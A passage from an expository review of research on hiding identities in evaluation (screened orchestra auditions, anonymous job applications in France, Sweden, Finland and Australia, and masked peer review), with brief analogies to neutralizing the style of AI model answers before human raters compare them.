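Fang and O'Flaherty asked whether screens had also helped Asian musicians. They used published lists of characteristic surnames to identify Asian players on rosters from 1931 to 1995. Goldin and Rouse had replaced the orchestras' names with letters, but Fang and O'Flaherty wrote to the archives and matched eight of the eleven orchestras to the dates they adopted screens.

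They compared each orchestra before and after it introduced a screen, controlling for permanent differences between orchestras and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. Screens were associated with an increase of 0.57 percentage points in the share of Asian players, or about half a musician in an orchestra of 100. That was not trivial at a time when few of these orchestras had more than five or six Asian members. In a separate model of new hires, orchestras hired about four times as many Asian players with screens as without.

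These results are statistically much stronger than Goldin and Rouse's, but they come from rosters, which list only the musicians who were hired. Without data on who auditioned, Fang and O'Flaherty cannot tell whether the results reflect fairer juries or more Asian applicants. They argue that both would reflect less discrimination, since people who expect unfair treatment may not pay to travel to an audition. They also cite Goldin and Rouse as showing that screens brought more women to auditions, but Goldin and Rouse reported that they could not show this.

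A further difficulty is that the share of Asian players began to climb around 1985, when many more Asian musicians may have been reaching professional level. The year effects remove that growth only if it reached every orchestra equally. Unlike Goldin and Rouse's roster analysis, this one does not give each orchestra its own trend, so a screen would look effective if the orchestra was already attracting more Asian players when it put the screen up. The first result is also less precise than it appears. Players stay for decades, so the share of Asian members changes little from one year to the next, and the 463 annual observations contain much less information than 463 independent ones would.

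### Women trombonists and male flautists

The most informative recent data come from France. *Listen without Seeing* describes an early study of 94 competitions at five orchestras in the Paris region, which could not isolate the effect of the screen. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) assembled records of 322 competitions at 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They hypothesized that a jury's bias might depend on the instrument. Women are common among French orchestras' flautists and violinists and rare among their trombonists and tuba players, so a jury may picture a good player of each instrument as looking a certain way.

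The analysis excludes first rounds, in which juries quickly dismiss many candidates who are well below the standard. It also excludes any round that followed an unscreened one, because bias in the earlier round could have affected who advanced. From the remaining rounds, Parodi and colleagues randomly selected one performance per musician, for a total of 1,339.

They then estimated how the chance of passing a round depends on three things together: the candidate's sex, the presence of a screen, and s, the share of women among French orchestral players of the instrument. Their regression table is easy to misread. It uses screened rounds as the reference category, so the terms labelled "blind audition" describe what happens when there is no screen. Read that way, the coefficients give a woman's advantage over a man in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of passing divided by the probability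 of failing:

with a screen: 0.57 − 1.53 × s

without a screen: −0.84 + 2.02 × s

A positive value means that a woman is likelier to pass than a man. For a round with eight candidates, the full set of coefficients implies these chances of passing:

| Women among players of the instrument | Woman, screen | Man, screen | Woman, no screen | Man, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 27% | 25% | 38% |
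| 40% | 31% | 32% | 35% | 36% |
| 75% | 26% | 38% | 50% | 33% |

The sex that is rare on an instrument does better than the common sex behind a screen, and worse when the jury can see the players. On instruments with a fairly even mix of women and men, the screen makes almost no difference to the gap between them. The term for this three-way pattern is 3.55 with a standard error of 1.38, which is clearly distinguishable from zero, unlike the main American estimates.

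Parodi and colleagues attribute the screened results to what they call a survivor effect. A girl who takes up the trombone meets more discouragement than a boy, so a woman who is still playing it at a professional audition is likely to be unusually good. If the screened verdicts do measure quality, unscreened juries took being a woman as a sign of lower quality when it was a sign of higher quality. This kind of error is one of the conditions under which hiding a cue makes judgments more accurate.

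However, the orchestras did not assign screens at random. Only about 40% of rounds after the first used one, and the comparison is partly between orchestras that kept the screen up and orchestras that took it down. The model accounts for some orchestras passing more candidates than others, but not for differences in how they treat women and men on particular instruments. It includes only one performance per musician, so it cannot be used to compare the same musician's results with and without a screen, as Goldin and Rouse did. A screen also hides age, race and the way a player moves, so an unscreened jury may have responded to more than sex. Experiments with silent video suggest that movement alone can sway listeners.

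The French pattern may help explain why the American results were so weak. In the French estimates, the screen helps women relative to men on instruments where women make up less than about 40% of players, and helps men relative to women above that share. If American juries behaved the same way, the screen would have helped women on the trombone and men on the flute, and much of its effect would have cancelled out in Goldin and Rouse's audition estimates, which combine all instruments.

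## Anonymized job applications in field experiments

The orchestras in these studies did not choose at random which auditions would have a screen. In 2009 and 2010, France's public employment service chose almost at random which job applications to anonymize, and minority candidates fared worse when employers could not see who they were. Public employers in Sweden and Finland ran less tightly controlled trials, in which minority candidates mostly fared better with anonymity. The results differ largely because some employers had already been treating minority applicants better than others had.

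### How employers anonymize an application

An employer can remove identifying details from the applications it receives, or give applicants a form that never asks for them. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review from the German labour economics institute IZA, compares several methods tried in a German trial that began in 2010. Blacking out text on finished applications was slow, expensive and prone to error. A standard form worked much better once it had been designed. It leaves most of the work to applicants and presents their qualifications in the same way, which makes them easier to compare. The form did not appear to discourage people from applying.

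Even anonymous application forms need to be checked for identifying details. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) evaluates a pilot in which the Swedish city of Gothenburg used such a form between 2004 and 2006. Applicants submitted the form alongside an ordinary application. It had space for their education, work experience, current employment and other relevant information, and included an instruction not to identify themselves. Personnel staff then checked each form for identifying details, numbered it and sent it to the hiring manager. The manager received the full application only after choosing whom to interview.

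For a pilot in 2020, Helsinki's staff wrote a summary of each application by hand. Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023), in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, report that the summaries left out the applicant's name, address, age, language skills and place of study. They gave the length of work experience but no dates. Managers still saw degrees, previous jobs and a motivation letter, whose wording can hint at who wrote it. The extra work of writing summaries probably helps explain why the researchers could confirm that the city had anonymized only 44 of the 99 openings it had earmarked.

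The French trial deleted the block of personal details at the top of the résumé, which is cheaper but leaves more clues. An employer could often guess a candidate's neighbourhood from the schools listed or ethnicity from the languages, and maternity leave revealed the candidate's sex. Helsinki's summaries removed some of these clues, but they also lost information that could be relevant. An applicant's languages, for example, may be a qualification for a job that involves dealing with the public.

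### The French experiment

In March 2006, a few months after riots in the suburbs of Paris and other cities, France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous résumés. The government never issued the regulations needed to put it into force. In 2009, the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, began a voluntary trial in eight of France's roughly 100 departments.

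Pôle Emploi offered firms a free service in which one of its agents picked out suitable applicants for a vacancy. It invited every firm with more than 50 employees that requested this service for a job lasting over three months to take part in the experiment. According to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies, 1,005 firms (62%) accepted. The agent first chose a pool of résumés. A random draw then decided whether the firm received the whole pool with or without personal details. Because the draw came second, the agent could not pick different people for the anonymous vacancies.

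The researchers followed 1,268 applicants for 598 jobs. They counted as minority candidates immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of officially deprived neighbourhoods. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a report in an English-language newspaper in France, gives the interview rates:

| | With personal details | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
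| Other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

Anonymity cut minority candidates' chance of an interview by more than half and raised everyone else's by about a third. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that the gap in interview rates between the two groups was 2.4 percentage points when resumes showed personal details and 13 points when they didn't. The gap in hiring rates widened too, by 3.7 points. Firms held about as many interviews as before and took no longer to hire, so anonymity mainly changed who got the interviews.

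The treatment was weaker than full anonymization because firms in both groups also received applications from elsewhere, which Pôle Emploi had not anonymized. An anonymous candidate might have been competing with people whose names the employer knew.

The trial included only firms that had agreed to take part, so The Connexion went too far in taking the results to suggest that French employers do not discriminate by origin and in fact favour minorities.

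### Volunteers and gaps in the résumé

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, who ran the evaluation, offer two explanations in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). One is that the firms that volunteered were unusual. The researchers could check this because they also collected data on firms that declined. Among firms that saw personal details, those that had volunteered were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as those that had refused. The trial therefore hid names from employers who had been using them in minority candidates' favour, while the employers most likely to use names against those candidates still saw them.

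Even the firms that volunteered interviewed minority candidates slightly less often than others when they could see names, so "in their favour" does not mean that minority candidates were more likely to get an interview. Minority candidates had more interruptions in their work histories, and the 13-point gap in the anonymous group indicates how far behind they fell when firms saw only the rest of the résumé. Seeing who the candidates were closed most of that gap.

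The other explanation is that anonymizing résumés removes context. Participating firms gave less weight to a gap in a résumé when they knew that the candidate belonged to a minority. They may have attributed the gap to discrimination by other employers or to a shortage of jobs nearby. An employer reading an anonymous résumé sees the gap but has no such reason to excuse it.

Anonymizing applications can hurt minority candidates even if the employer is fair. In an invented example, a year out of work lowers the expected quality of a majority candidate by 10 points but that of a minority candidate by only 4, because minority candidates often spend a year out of work through no fault of their own. If two-thirds of the candidates with gaps belong to the majority, an employer who cannot tell the groups apart should deduct the average, which is 8 points. The minority candidate then loses 4 points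 too many and the majority candidate 2 too few. An employer who knew each candidate's group would use it here only to decide how much the gap should count.

IZA also mentions that employers may have inferred candidates' backgrounds from their schools and languages. That could explain why some discrimination persisted despite anonymization, but not why minority candidates did so much worse than when employers could see their names.

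The two main explanations have different implications for a compulsory scheme. If the problem was only that well-disposed firms had volunteered, a law would also cover firms that had been turning minority candidates away, and the average effect might become positive. If the problem was lost context, a law would do the same harm at every firm that had been making allowances for minority candidates. The trial cannot show how much each explanation contributed, because no firm that refused to take part received anonymous résumés. The explanations also overlap, since firms that make such allowances may be more likely to volunteer. Interview rates also don't show whether the candidates would have done the job well enough to justify those allowances.

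The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. J-PAL points out that a compulsory scheme might have worked differently, so the trial is better evidence against the voluntary version than against the law France had passed.

Helsinki's summaries happened to avoid the problem with gaps because they left out dates. An employer who hides a candidate's identity can also hide the cues that are hard to interpret without it. Rewriting model answers raises a similar problem. A one-sentence answer may seem expert or evasive depending on its tone, so if the rewrite neutralizes the tone but keeps the answer short, the rater has to guess which it was.

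### Why the effect changes direction

When applications hide a group's identity, recruiters can no longer favor or penalize its members. The group's chances improve if recruiters had been penalizing it, worsen if they had been favoring it, and change little if they had been doing neither. IZA therefore recommends finding out which of the three applies before introducing anonymous applications. The eight organizations in the German trial included examples of all three.

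Recruiters in Gothenburg appear to have marked down applicants because of their sex or origin. Åslund and Nordström Skans compared 3,529 applicants for 109 jobs in three city districts, two of which used an anonymous application form. In the district with ordinary applications, women and people of non-Western origin were less likely to get an interview than similarly qualified men and people of Swedish origin. In the districts with anonymous applications, neither sex nor origin made a difference to the chance of an interview.

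The city did not choose the districts at random, but selected the two that used anonymous applications from seven districts and offices that had expressed interest. In the comparison district, 48% of residents were foreign-born, compared with 15% and 28% in the other two. These differences are less of a concern because all three districts recruited from the same local labour market, the researchers had detailed data on qualifications, and personnel offices rather than hiring managers had volunteered. The comparison district's personnel office disliked anonymous applications because it thought they would hinder its efforts to employ a more diverse staff. Yet applicants' origins still counted against them in that district, so an employer's stated commitment to diversity may be a poor guide to what its managers do.

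In Helsinki, too, applicants with foreign-sounding first names started at a disadvantage. Before the pilot, 4.0% of them got an interview for the kinds of jobs involved, compared with 8.3% of applicants with Finnish-sounding names. Kanninen and colleagues compared how these rates changed in 13 job titles that the city had selected for anonymous hiring with how they changed in its other job titles. Anonymity raised the interview rate of applicants with foreign-sounding names by 4.9 percentage points relative to other applicants, enough to close the gap, though the standard error was 2.9 points. It made no clear difference to women, who already got interviews more often than men. The main objection to the French trial does not apply here, because the city rather than each manager decided which jobs to anonymize.

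In the Australian public service, officials were favouring the groups that anonymity usually aims to protect. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 officials from 14 agencies to choose five candidates from 16 fictitious CVs for a management job. A third version of the CVs had only numbers, while two others had names. The named versions were identical except that every man in one was a woman in the other, so that "Gary Richards" became "Wendy Richards". Any difference in how officials treated the two must therefore have come from the name. These are the changes in a candidate's chance of making the shortlist when officials could see who the candidate was:

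| Candidate | Change compared with the anonymous CV |
|---|---|
| Women | +2.9% |
| Men | −3.2% |
| Minority women | +8.6% |
| Minority men | +5.8% |
| Indigenous woman | +22.2% |
| Indigenous man | +9.4% |

The percentages are relative. With five places for 16 candidates, the average chance of selection was 31%, so a woman's name added less than one percentage point. The effects for women and men were small but statistically significant. Among the individual minority candidates, only the Indigenous woman's advantage was significant at the usual threshold.

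The effect also varied widely around the average. When they could identify the candidates, male officials were 13.6% more likely to shortlist minority women, female officials 5.5%, and human resources staff 41.4%. Some agencies showed no significant favouritism, while one was 55.4% more likely to shortlist minority men. With so many subgroups, chance probably contributed to a few of the extreme figures.

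The officials knew they were taking part in a study and that nobody would get the job, so favouring a minority candidate had no consequences. Hiscox and colleagues tried to identify participants who had guessed that the study was about bias, and found the same results after excluding them, but people may want to look fair even if they haven't guessed a study's purpose. An earlier Australian experiment, which sent fictitious applications to real employers for entry-level jobs, found discrimination against ethnic minorities. Both results could be right, since they concern different employers and jobs, but the earlier experiment measured what employers did when they had a vacancy to fill.

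Smaller trials fit the same pattern. IZA describes an experiment at a European economics institute that was hiring postdoctoral researchers and wanted more women. Anonymous applications lowered women's chances of an interview and changed how much weight publications carried in the decision. In two trials in a Dutch city's administration, in 2006 and 2007, applicants from ethnic minorities were as likely as others to receive a job offer, with or without anonymous applications. The Public Service Commission of Canada reported in 2018 that hiding names had neither helped nor harmed visible minorities in its pilot.

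The same reasoning applies to polish in model answers. Some raters may mark down an answer that reads like an advertisement, and rewriting it in a neutral style would improve its score. A developer would need to know whether raters reward or penalize polish before removing it, and an overall average could mislead if raters differ as much as the Australian agencies did.

### Whether discrimination returns at the interview

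An interview reveals most of what an anonymous application hides, so an employer determined to avoid a group can still reject its members afterwards, and they will have spent time on interviews they had no chance of passing. But the interviewer also learns far more about applicants than their applications showed. An employer who used group membership only as a clue to quality therefore has less need of it by then, while one who dislikes the group will still discriminate.

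In the Gothenburg districts that used anonymous applications, women were more likely to be interviewed and to receive an offer. Applicants of non-Western origin were also more likely to be interviewed, but had no measurable increase in job offers, which suggests that discrimination against them was postponed until after the application stage. Eurofound, an EU research agency, cautions that the estimates are too uncertain to establish a backlash at the interview stage.

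In Helsinki, by contrast, anonymity raised the hiring rate of applicants with foreign-sounding first names by 7.2 percentage points relative to other applicants, with a standard error of 1.5. This effect is surprisingly large. It exceeds the increase in interviews, even though managers could see full applications by the time they made an offer. It also exceeds the hiring gap before the pilot, when 0.7% of these applicants and 5.0% of those with Finnish-sounding names were hired.

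There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Only 930 people had applied for the selected job titles before the pilot, and about one in nine had a foreign-sounding first name, so the 0.7% represents roughly one person. The pilot led to 62 hires. The identity of the person hired is also missing from the city's records more often for the anonymized job titles than for the others. When Kanninen and colleagues classified applicants by first language instead of first name, the effect fell to 4.1 points, about the size of the original gap. The estimates give no sign that the gains disappeared at the interview, but they are weak evidence of how large the gains were.

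Kanninen and colleagues also looked for signs that managers had hired less suitable people. Those hired for the anonymized job titles earned about €219 more over their first 11 months than the comparison would predict, and stayed about as long. But the standard error on the earnings estimate was €1,426, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a substantial gain.

Evidence from other decisions is similarly mixed. In *Anonymous Loan Applications and Racial Disparities*, Ruan studied an online lending platform in Singapore, where minority applicants were 10% less likely than otherwise identical Chinese applicants to receive an initial offer. The disparity vanished when the platform made applications anonymous. Lenders still met applicants in person before making a loan, and the racial gap in completed loans shrank by only 8%. In a 2024 study of age-blind hiring, the economist David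 Neumark found that hiding applicants' ages postponed the disparity. Older applicants reached the interview about as often as younger ones when employers did not know their ages, but they received fewer offers after interviews.

Postponement is less of a problem if the decision ends with the blinded stage. A rater who compares two neutralized answers never sees the originals, so their polish cannot influence the vote later. Style can still influence users, because they will read the finished model's answers in whatever style it writes.

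### How applicants respond

Applicants seem to like anonymity. In the experiments in *More Than Bias Reduction?* (2026), potential applicants rated anonymized résumés above standard forms, which are cheapest for employers, and rated traditional résumés lowest. This ranking did not depend on their sex or migration background. People thought better of the standard forms when the employer explained that they were meant to promote equal opportunities.

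Announcing anonymity can also change who applies. Helsinki's job advertisements said when a recruitment would be anonymous, and those openings attracted almost six more applicants each (the average before the pilot was 19). Women's share of applicants rose by about 6 percentage points. The share with foreign-sounding names, the group the city most wanted to attract, may have fallen by about 3 points. Kanninen and colleagues speculate that people in this group may have taken the announcement as a sign that the workplace had few employees of foreign origin.

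Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, examined what happens after people apply. They recruited Americans online to play job candidates and recruiters. Candidates took a short coding-skills test, then chose between taking a guaranteed payment and applying for an opportunity that would pay more if a recruiter picked them. Their résumés gave their education, favourite subject and results on two of the ten test questions. The ordinary version also gave their sex and age.

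The first results matched what supporters of blinding hope for. Recruiters who saw ordinary résumés were less likely to choose women than other candidates with the same résumé, particularly among the top performers. Women were more willing to apply when the résumé was blind, while men were equally willing either way. Better performers also preferred blind résumés more strongly.

Boring and colleagues then told every candidate, truthfully, that a certain recruiter would not have hired them. They chose at random whether this was a recruiter who had seen a blind résumé or an ordinary one. Rejection made people less willing to apply again, and a blind rejection discouraged women and older people much more than an ordinary one. A woman rejected by a recruiter who knew her sex can attribute the decision to prejudice, but after a blind rejection the most likely reason is her qualifications. Some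 of the extra applications that blinding had attracted were therefore lost after the first rejection.

Boring and colleagues' experiment suggests that blinding makes negative feedback more persuasive, which helps people whom the evaluator judged accurately and harms those who were merely unlucky. This does not make blinding harmful overall. In their simulations, the people hired under the blind procedure were at least as skilled and included at least as many women and older people. The experiment also had low stakes and a single rejection, whereas a real job search may involve dozens.

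Job-seekers who have the choice often hide their names. Boring and colleagues describe a French service that let people apply for vacancies without a CV. In about 1.3 million applications from 2014 and 2015, only around 20% of candidates let the recruiter see their names at first. Individual candidates became more likely to hide their names over their first several applications, perhaps in response to rejections. When concealment is voluntary, however, hiding a name can itself become a cue. According to IZA, the people who hid their names and sex in a Swedish job database from 1997 were probably those who expected discrimination, so they cannot simply be compared with the rest.

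### Who chooses to hide information

Few employers use blinding unless required to. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, describe their earlier survey of more than 800 human resources professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Of these, 81% had never worked at an organization that used blinding at any stage of hiring, and 80% had never received training about it. The sample does not represent all American employers, but the figures suggest that the practice is uncommon. Fath and colleagues think employers may consider uniform rules unsuitable for very different jobs, or may hesitate to limit managers' freedom.

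Managers seem to resent anonymous applications. After the Gothenburg pilot, 60% of the managers who had used them viewed them negatively, compared with 20% in the district that had not used them.

In early 2021, Helsinki made its compulsory scheme optional, and managers then chose to anonymize only 1.6% of openings. Men, younger managers and native Finnish speakers were more likely to choose it. None of these characteristics had clearly predicted anonymization during the pilot, when the city made the decision. Kanninen and colleagues had no measure of how much each manager discriminated, so they cannot say whether the managers who chose anonymization were those who most needed it. If they needed it least, the optional scheme would have had little discrimination to remove and might have repeated the French result.

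Fath and colleagues also tested whether employers could encourage managers to blind themselves. They gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of seven kinds of information about applicants for an imaginary job. Five, such as skills and work experience, were useful for the decision, and two could introduce bias. When participants had to tick what they wanted to see, they chose the potentially biasing items 22% of the time. When they had to tick what they didn't want to see, they left those items in 32% of the time. They chose to see the useful information about 90% of the time either way.

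Participants chose potentially biasing items less often for a colleague (21% of the time) than for themselves (33%), which fits earlier findings that people consider themselves less prone to bias than others. They also avoided obvious sources of bias much more often than subtle ones. Participants whose checklist offered race and sex asked for them 17% of the time, while those whose checklist offered a name and a photograph asked for them 37% of the time, although a name and a photograph usually reveal both race and sex.

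## Masked peer review and reviewers' scores

The trials of anonymous job applications measured who got interviews and jobs, but researchers could learn little from them about whether employers chose better people. Research on peer review can go further, because public records show whether a paper was published after review and whether other researchers cited it. Experiments with masked review can therefore test whether hiding authors' identities changes reviewers' scores and whether it makes reviewers better at finding good work.

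### One paper, two authors

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. Both then helped turn the paper into an experiment, reported in *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022). A journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the finance paper, naming only Smith to some, only Inoua to others and neither to the rest.

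The main comparison uses 313 reviews from people whose invitations had named no author, so a name could not have influenced who agreed to review. These reviewers saw a name, if at all, only on the manuscript. They made these recommendations:

| Author named on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| Nobody | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
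| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Smith's name also raised the paper's ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, although every reviewer saw the same ones. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect in psychology, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of others. They doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, who would never learn their names.

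Smith really was an author, and a reviewer could reasonably expect a laureate's paper to be good. But these reviewers had the whole paper to read and should have had little need of its author's reputation. The experiment cannot show which group judged the paper correctly, because it used only one paper and had no independent measure of its quality. It also compared two extremes of academic fame, so it provides little evidence about the effect of smaller differences in reputation.

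In ordinary single-blind review, the invitation names the author too, and this affects who agrees to review. Of the people who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were more lenient than those who learned the name later. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this, Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained large.

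The Scientist's *Study* describes a similar experiment from 2016, in which Kanu Okike and colleagues sent a mock manuscript to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal. They told half the reviewers that two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons had written it. The results again suggested that hiding names could reduce bias.

### Losing the advantage of a name

Names have had smaller effects in experiments that covered a journal's or conference's ordinary submissions. In the late 1980s, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Figures that Uchida takes from Blank's 1991 article imply these acceptance rates:

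| Authors' institution | Single-blind | Double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 23.5% | 19.1% |
| Lower-ranked | 9.9% | 7.6% |

Blind referees were stricter with both groups, and the gap between them narrowed only from 13.5 to 11.5 percentage points. Authors at institutions just below the very top lost the most. Their acceptance rate fell from 20.9% to 13.4%, while the rate for the highest-ranked institutions barely changed. Blank also found that referees correctly identified the author of about 46% of the masked papers. If they recognized the most famous authors most easily, that could explain why the highest-ranked institutions were barely affected.

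In 2017, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues published an experiment they ran at a conference on web search and data mining. According to *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications*, reviewers who saw names were more likely than double-blind reviewers to favour famous authors and submissions from top universities and companies. Uchida objects that reviewers had some choice over which papers they reviewed. Someone who could see the names might have sought out a famous author's paper, so the results may partly reflect who reviewed each paper.

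The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) reports that the British Ecological Society's journal *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned about 3,700 papers to single-blind or double-blind review over three years. Its editors concluded that single-blind review gives an advantage to authors from wealthy countries and to those with better English. Masking a paper hides its author's country but doesn't change the English, so reviewers can still penalize awkward writing. Similarly, hiding which model wrote an answer leaves the answer's style unchanged.

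A much smaller pilot, described in an abstract from the Peer Review Congress, found no significant change in editors' decisions to reject papers, transfer them or send them for review. But it compared only 95 manuscripts from before the change with 102 from after, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The largest of these studies was not randomized. ICLR, a leading AI conference, switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (Sun, 2022) compares 5,027 submissions from before and after the switch. Once reviewers could no longer see names, ratings fell for the most-cited third of research groups but did not rise for the least-cited third. Sun suggests that reviewers had been favoring famous researchers and treating everyone else as more or less anonymous. The change had little effect on acceptances, partly because many papers from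 famous groups scored above the threshold either way.

In 2020, ICLR also replaced its 10-point rating scale with a 4-point one, and Sun estimates that this reduced the advantage of prestige about four times as much as blinding had. A coarse scale gives reviewers less room to express a slight preference, because two similar papers get the same score. A preference comparison can have the opposite effect if the rater has to pick a winner, because even a slight liking for one answer's style then decides the vote.

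### Agreement and accuracy

Changes in scores do not show whether the new scores are better, which could mean more reliable or more valid. Reliability is how closely repeated evaluations of the same work agree, and validity is how well they measure what they are supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

If r is the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

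reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.25, as is typical in the experiments below, one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.25, the average of three reviewers' scores has 0.5, and the average of nine has 0.75. Low reliability also limits validity. If reviewers' errors are unrelated to what happens later, the correlation between an average score and any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With three reviewers, that limit is about 0.71, even if the outcome is a perfect measure of quality.

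Reviewers' scores can be reliable without being valid, because reviewers can agree for a bad reason. If they all give a famous author an extra point, their scores move together, which raises the measured reliability. Hiding the name removes this shared error, so reviewers may disagree more even as their judgments improve.

This may be what happened at ICLR, where reviewers disagreed more after the switch to double-blind review. Sun describes this as a loss of reliability but also reports that papers rejected after the switch had far fewer citations two years later than those rejected before it. That suggests blind reviewers turned away fewer good papers. However, the rejected papers come from different years, and other changes at the conference or in the field could have affected their citations.

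Developers who neutralize model answers should expect the same ambiguity. If most raters like bullet points, removing them could make raters agree less often but vote more accurately. A developer who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that neutralization had failed.

### 530 submissions reviewed both ways

In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues measured reliability and validity in the same experiment. The Society for Judgment and Decision Making received 530 submissions for talks at its 2018 meeting, each a 600-word abstract. The researchers randomly assigned 113 reviewers to single-blind or double-blind review, and each rated about 30 submissions. Every submission received at least three reviews of each kind.

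Both kinds of review were moderately reliable. The conference had room for 108 talks, about a fifth of the submissions. A programme chosen from the single-blind ratings would have shared only about 40% of its talks with one chosen from the double-blind ratings, compared with about 20% for two programmes drawn at random.

Most of the other 60% could have come from ordinary disagreement between reviewers, even if all the reviewers in both programmes had seen the names, or none had. Suppose that reviewers' ratings follow a bell curve and that any two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.25. Two panels of three reviewers following exactly the same procedure would then agree on only about 44% of the top fifth.

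The study's supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, estimates how several characteristics of the authors were related to ratings, controlling for the others. The estimates are in standard deviations of the ratings:

| Characteristic | Single-blind | Double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| First author is a PhD student rather than a full professor | +0.62 | +0.05 |
| Authors more senior on average (by one standard deviation) | +0.15 | +0.06 |
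| First author is Asian rather than white | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| First author is a man rather than a woman | +0.18 | +0.38 |
| More of the authors are men (by one standard deviation) | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Single-blind reviewers appear to have favoured PhD students who worked with senior colleagues. Research on status might lead one to expect the opposite, although a reviewer might think a student needs the opportunity more than a professor does.

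The evidence for most of the other differences is weak. Neither estimate for Asian authors is distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two estimates is only barely distinguishable from zero. With conventional significance tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, the differences between the two systems by race, first author's sex and co-authors' seniority were no longer significant. A simpler model, in which each characteristic had the same effect under both systems, predicted the ratings about as well.

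Double-blind reviewers did not see the authors' names, so unless they guessed who the authors were, their higher ratings for men must reflect something in the abstracts, such as the topic, the writing or the quality of the work. The size of the effect depends on the analysis. The share of men among the authors includes the first author, so the last two rows of the table partly measure the same thing, which can push their estimates in opposite directions. In an analysis of papers with several authors that separated first authors from co-authors, the extra advantage for men under double-blind review shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The double-blind ratings would also have put slightly more women first authors on the programme, 39 compared with 35.

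To measure validity, Pleskac and colleagues recruited 18 faculty members and 12 students and early-career researchers to judge the talks. Neither kind of review predicted how good a talk was, how many people attended or how many questions they asked. But only submissions with high ratings became talks, so the test could not show whether reviewers had been right to reject the others. The results suggest that ratings are a poor guide to differences among the best submissions.

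The ratings were better predictors when the analysis included work that had not earned a talk. Both single-blind and double-blind ratings predicted how highly judges rated 57 submissions later presented as posters. They also predicted which of the 530 submissions became journal articles, as 276 had by March 2025. In a model that included both ratings, the double-blind rating was the stronger predictor of publication, while the single-blind rating was the stronger predictor of the journal's impact factor, which measures how often other researchers cite its articles. These results are too uncertain to show that either system is better. Single-blind reviewers saw the authors' names, but their ratings were not clearly better predictors.

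An earlier version of the study, *Blinded versus unblinded review*, concludes that the single-blind reviewers' preferences were not based on well-calibrated beliefs about the authors. It also notes that blinding prevents reviewers from taking into account that an author belongs to an under-represented group, a drawback that also arises in hiring.

### Five years of citations

Uchida's experiment took place during the review of submissions for the 2020 meeting of Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. It randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see the authors' names or not. Each of the 657 submissions went to two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't. Reviewers read a two-page summary, not a full paper, and scored it from 1 to 10. Their scores counted towards real decisions.

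Average scores were as follows:

| Person submitting the work | Reviewers saw names | Reviewers did not see names |
|---|---|---|
| Past the PhD | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| From a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| From a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Here too, hiding names removed an advantage without raising anyone else's scores. Senior applicants' scores fell by about a third of a point and students' scores stayed the same, which reduced the gap between them from 0.53 points to 0.18. The gap between institutions narrowed less, from 0.79 to 0.54. After Uchida corrected for testing several characteristics, the p-value for the change was 0.07 for students and 0.18 for institutions, so the evidence is stronger for students but not overwhelming. There was no significant effect by sex.

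When places are limited, lowering one group's scores helps the other. Uchida worked out which submissions Cosyne would have accepted using only the scores given with names visible, or only those given with names hidden, at its actual acceptance rate of about 61%. Students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than comparable senior applicants with names visible, and 1 point less likely with names hidden. The gap between institutions would have stayed about the same at that rate, but at an acceptance rate of 30%, hiding names would have cut it from 17 points to 7.

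Five years later, Uchida checked how the submissions had fared. About 71% had at least one citation and 55% had appeared in a journal. Reviewers' scores predicted citations equally well whether or not the reviewers had seen names. In both cases, a submission ranked 10 percentile points higher by score ranked on average 2.6 points higher in citations. Blind scores were, if anything, slightly better at predicting publication in influential journals.

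This is a demanding test for blinding, because source cues should be most useful when the work itself contains little information, and Cosyne's reviewers had only two pages to judge. Even so, seeing the authors' names did not help them identify the papers that would be cited.

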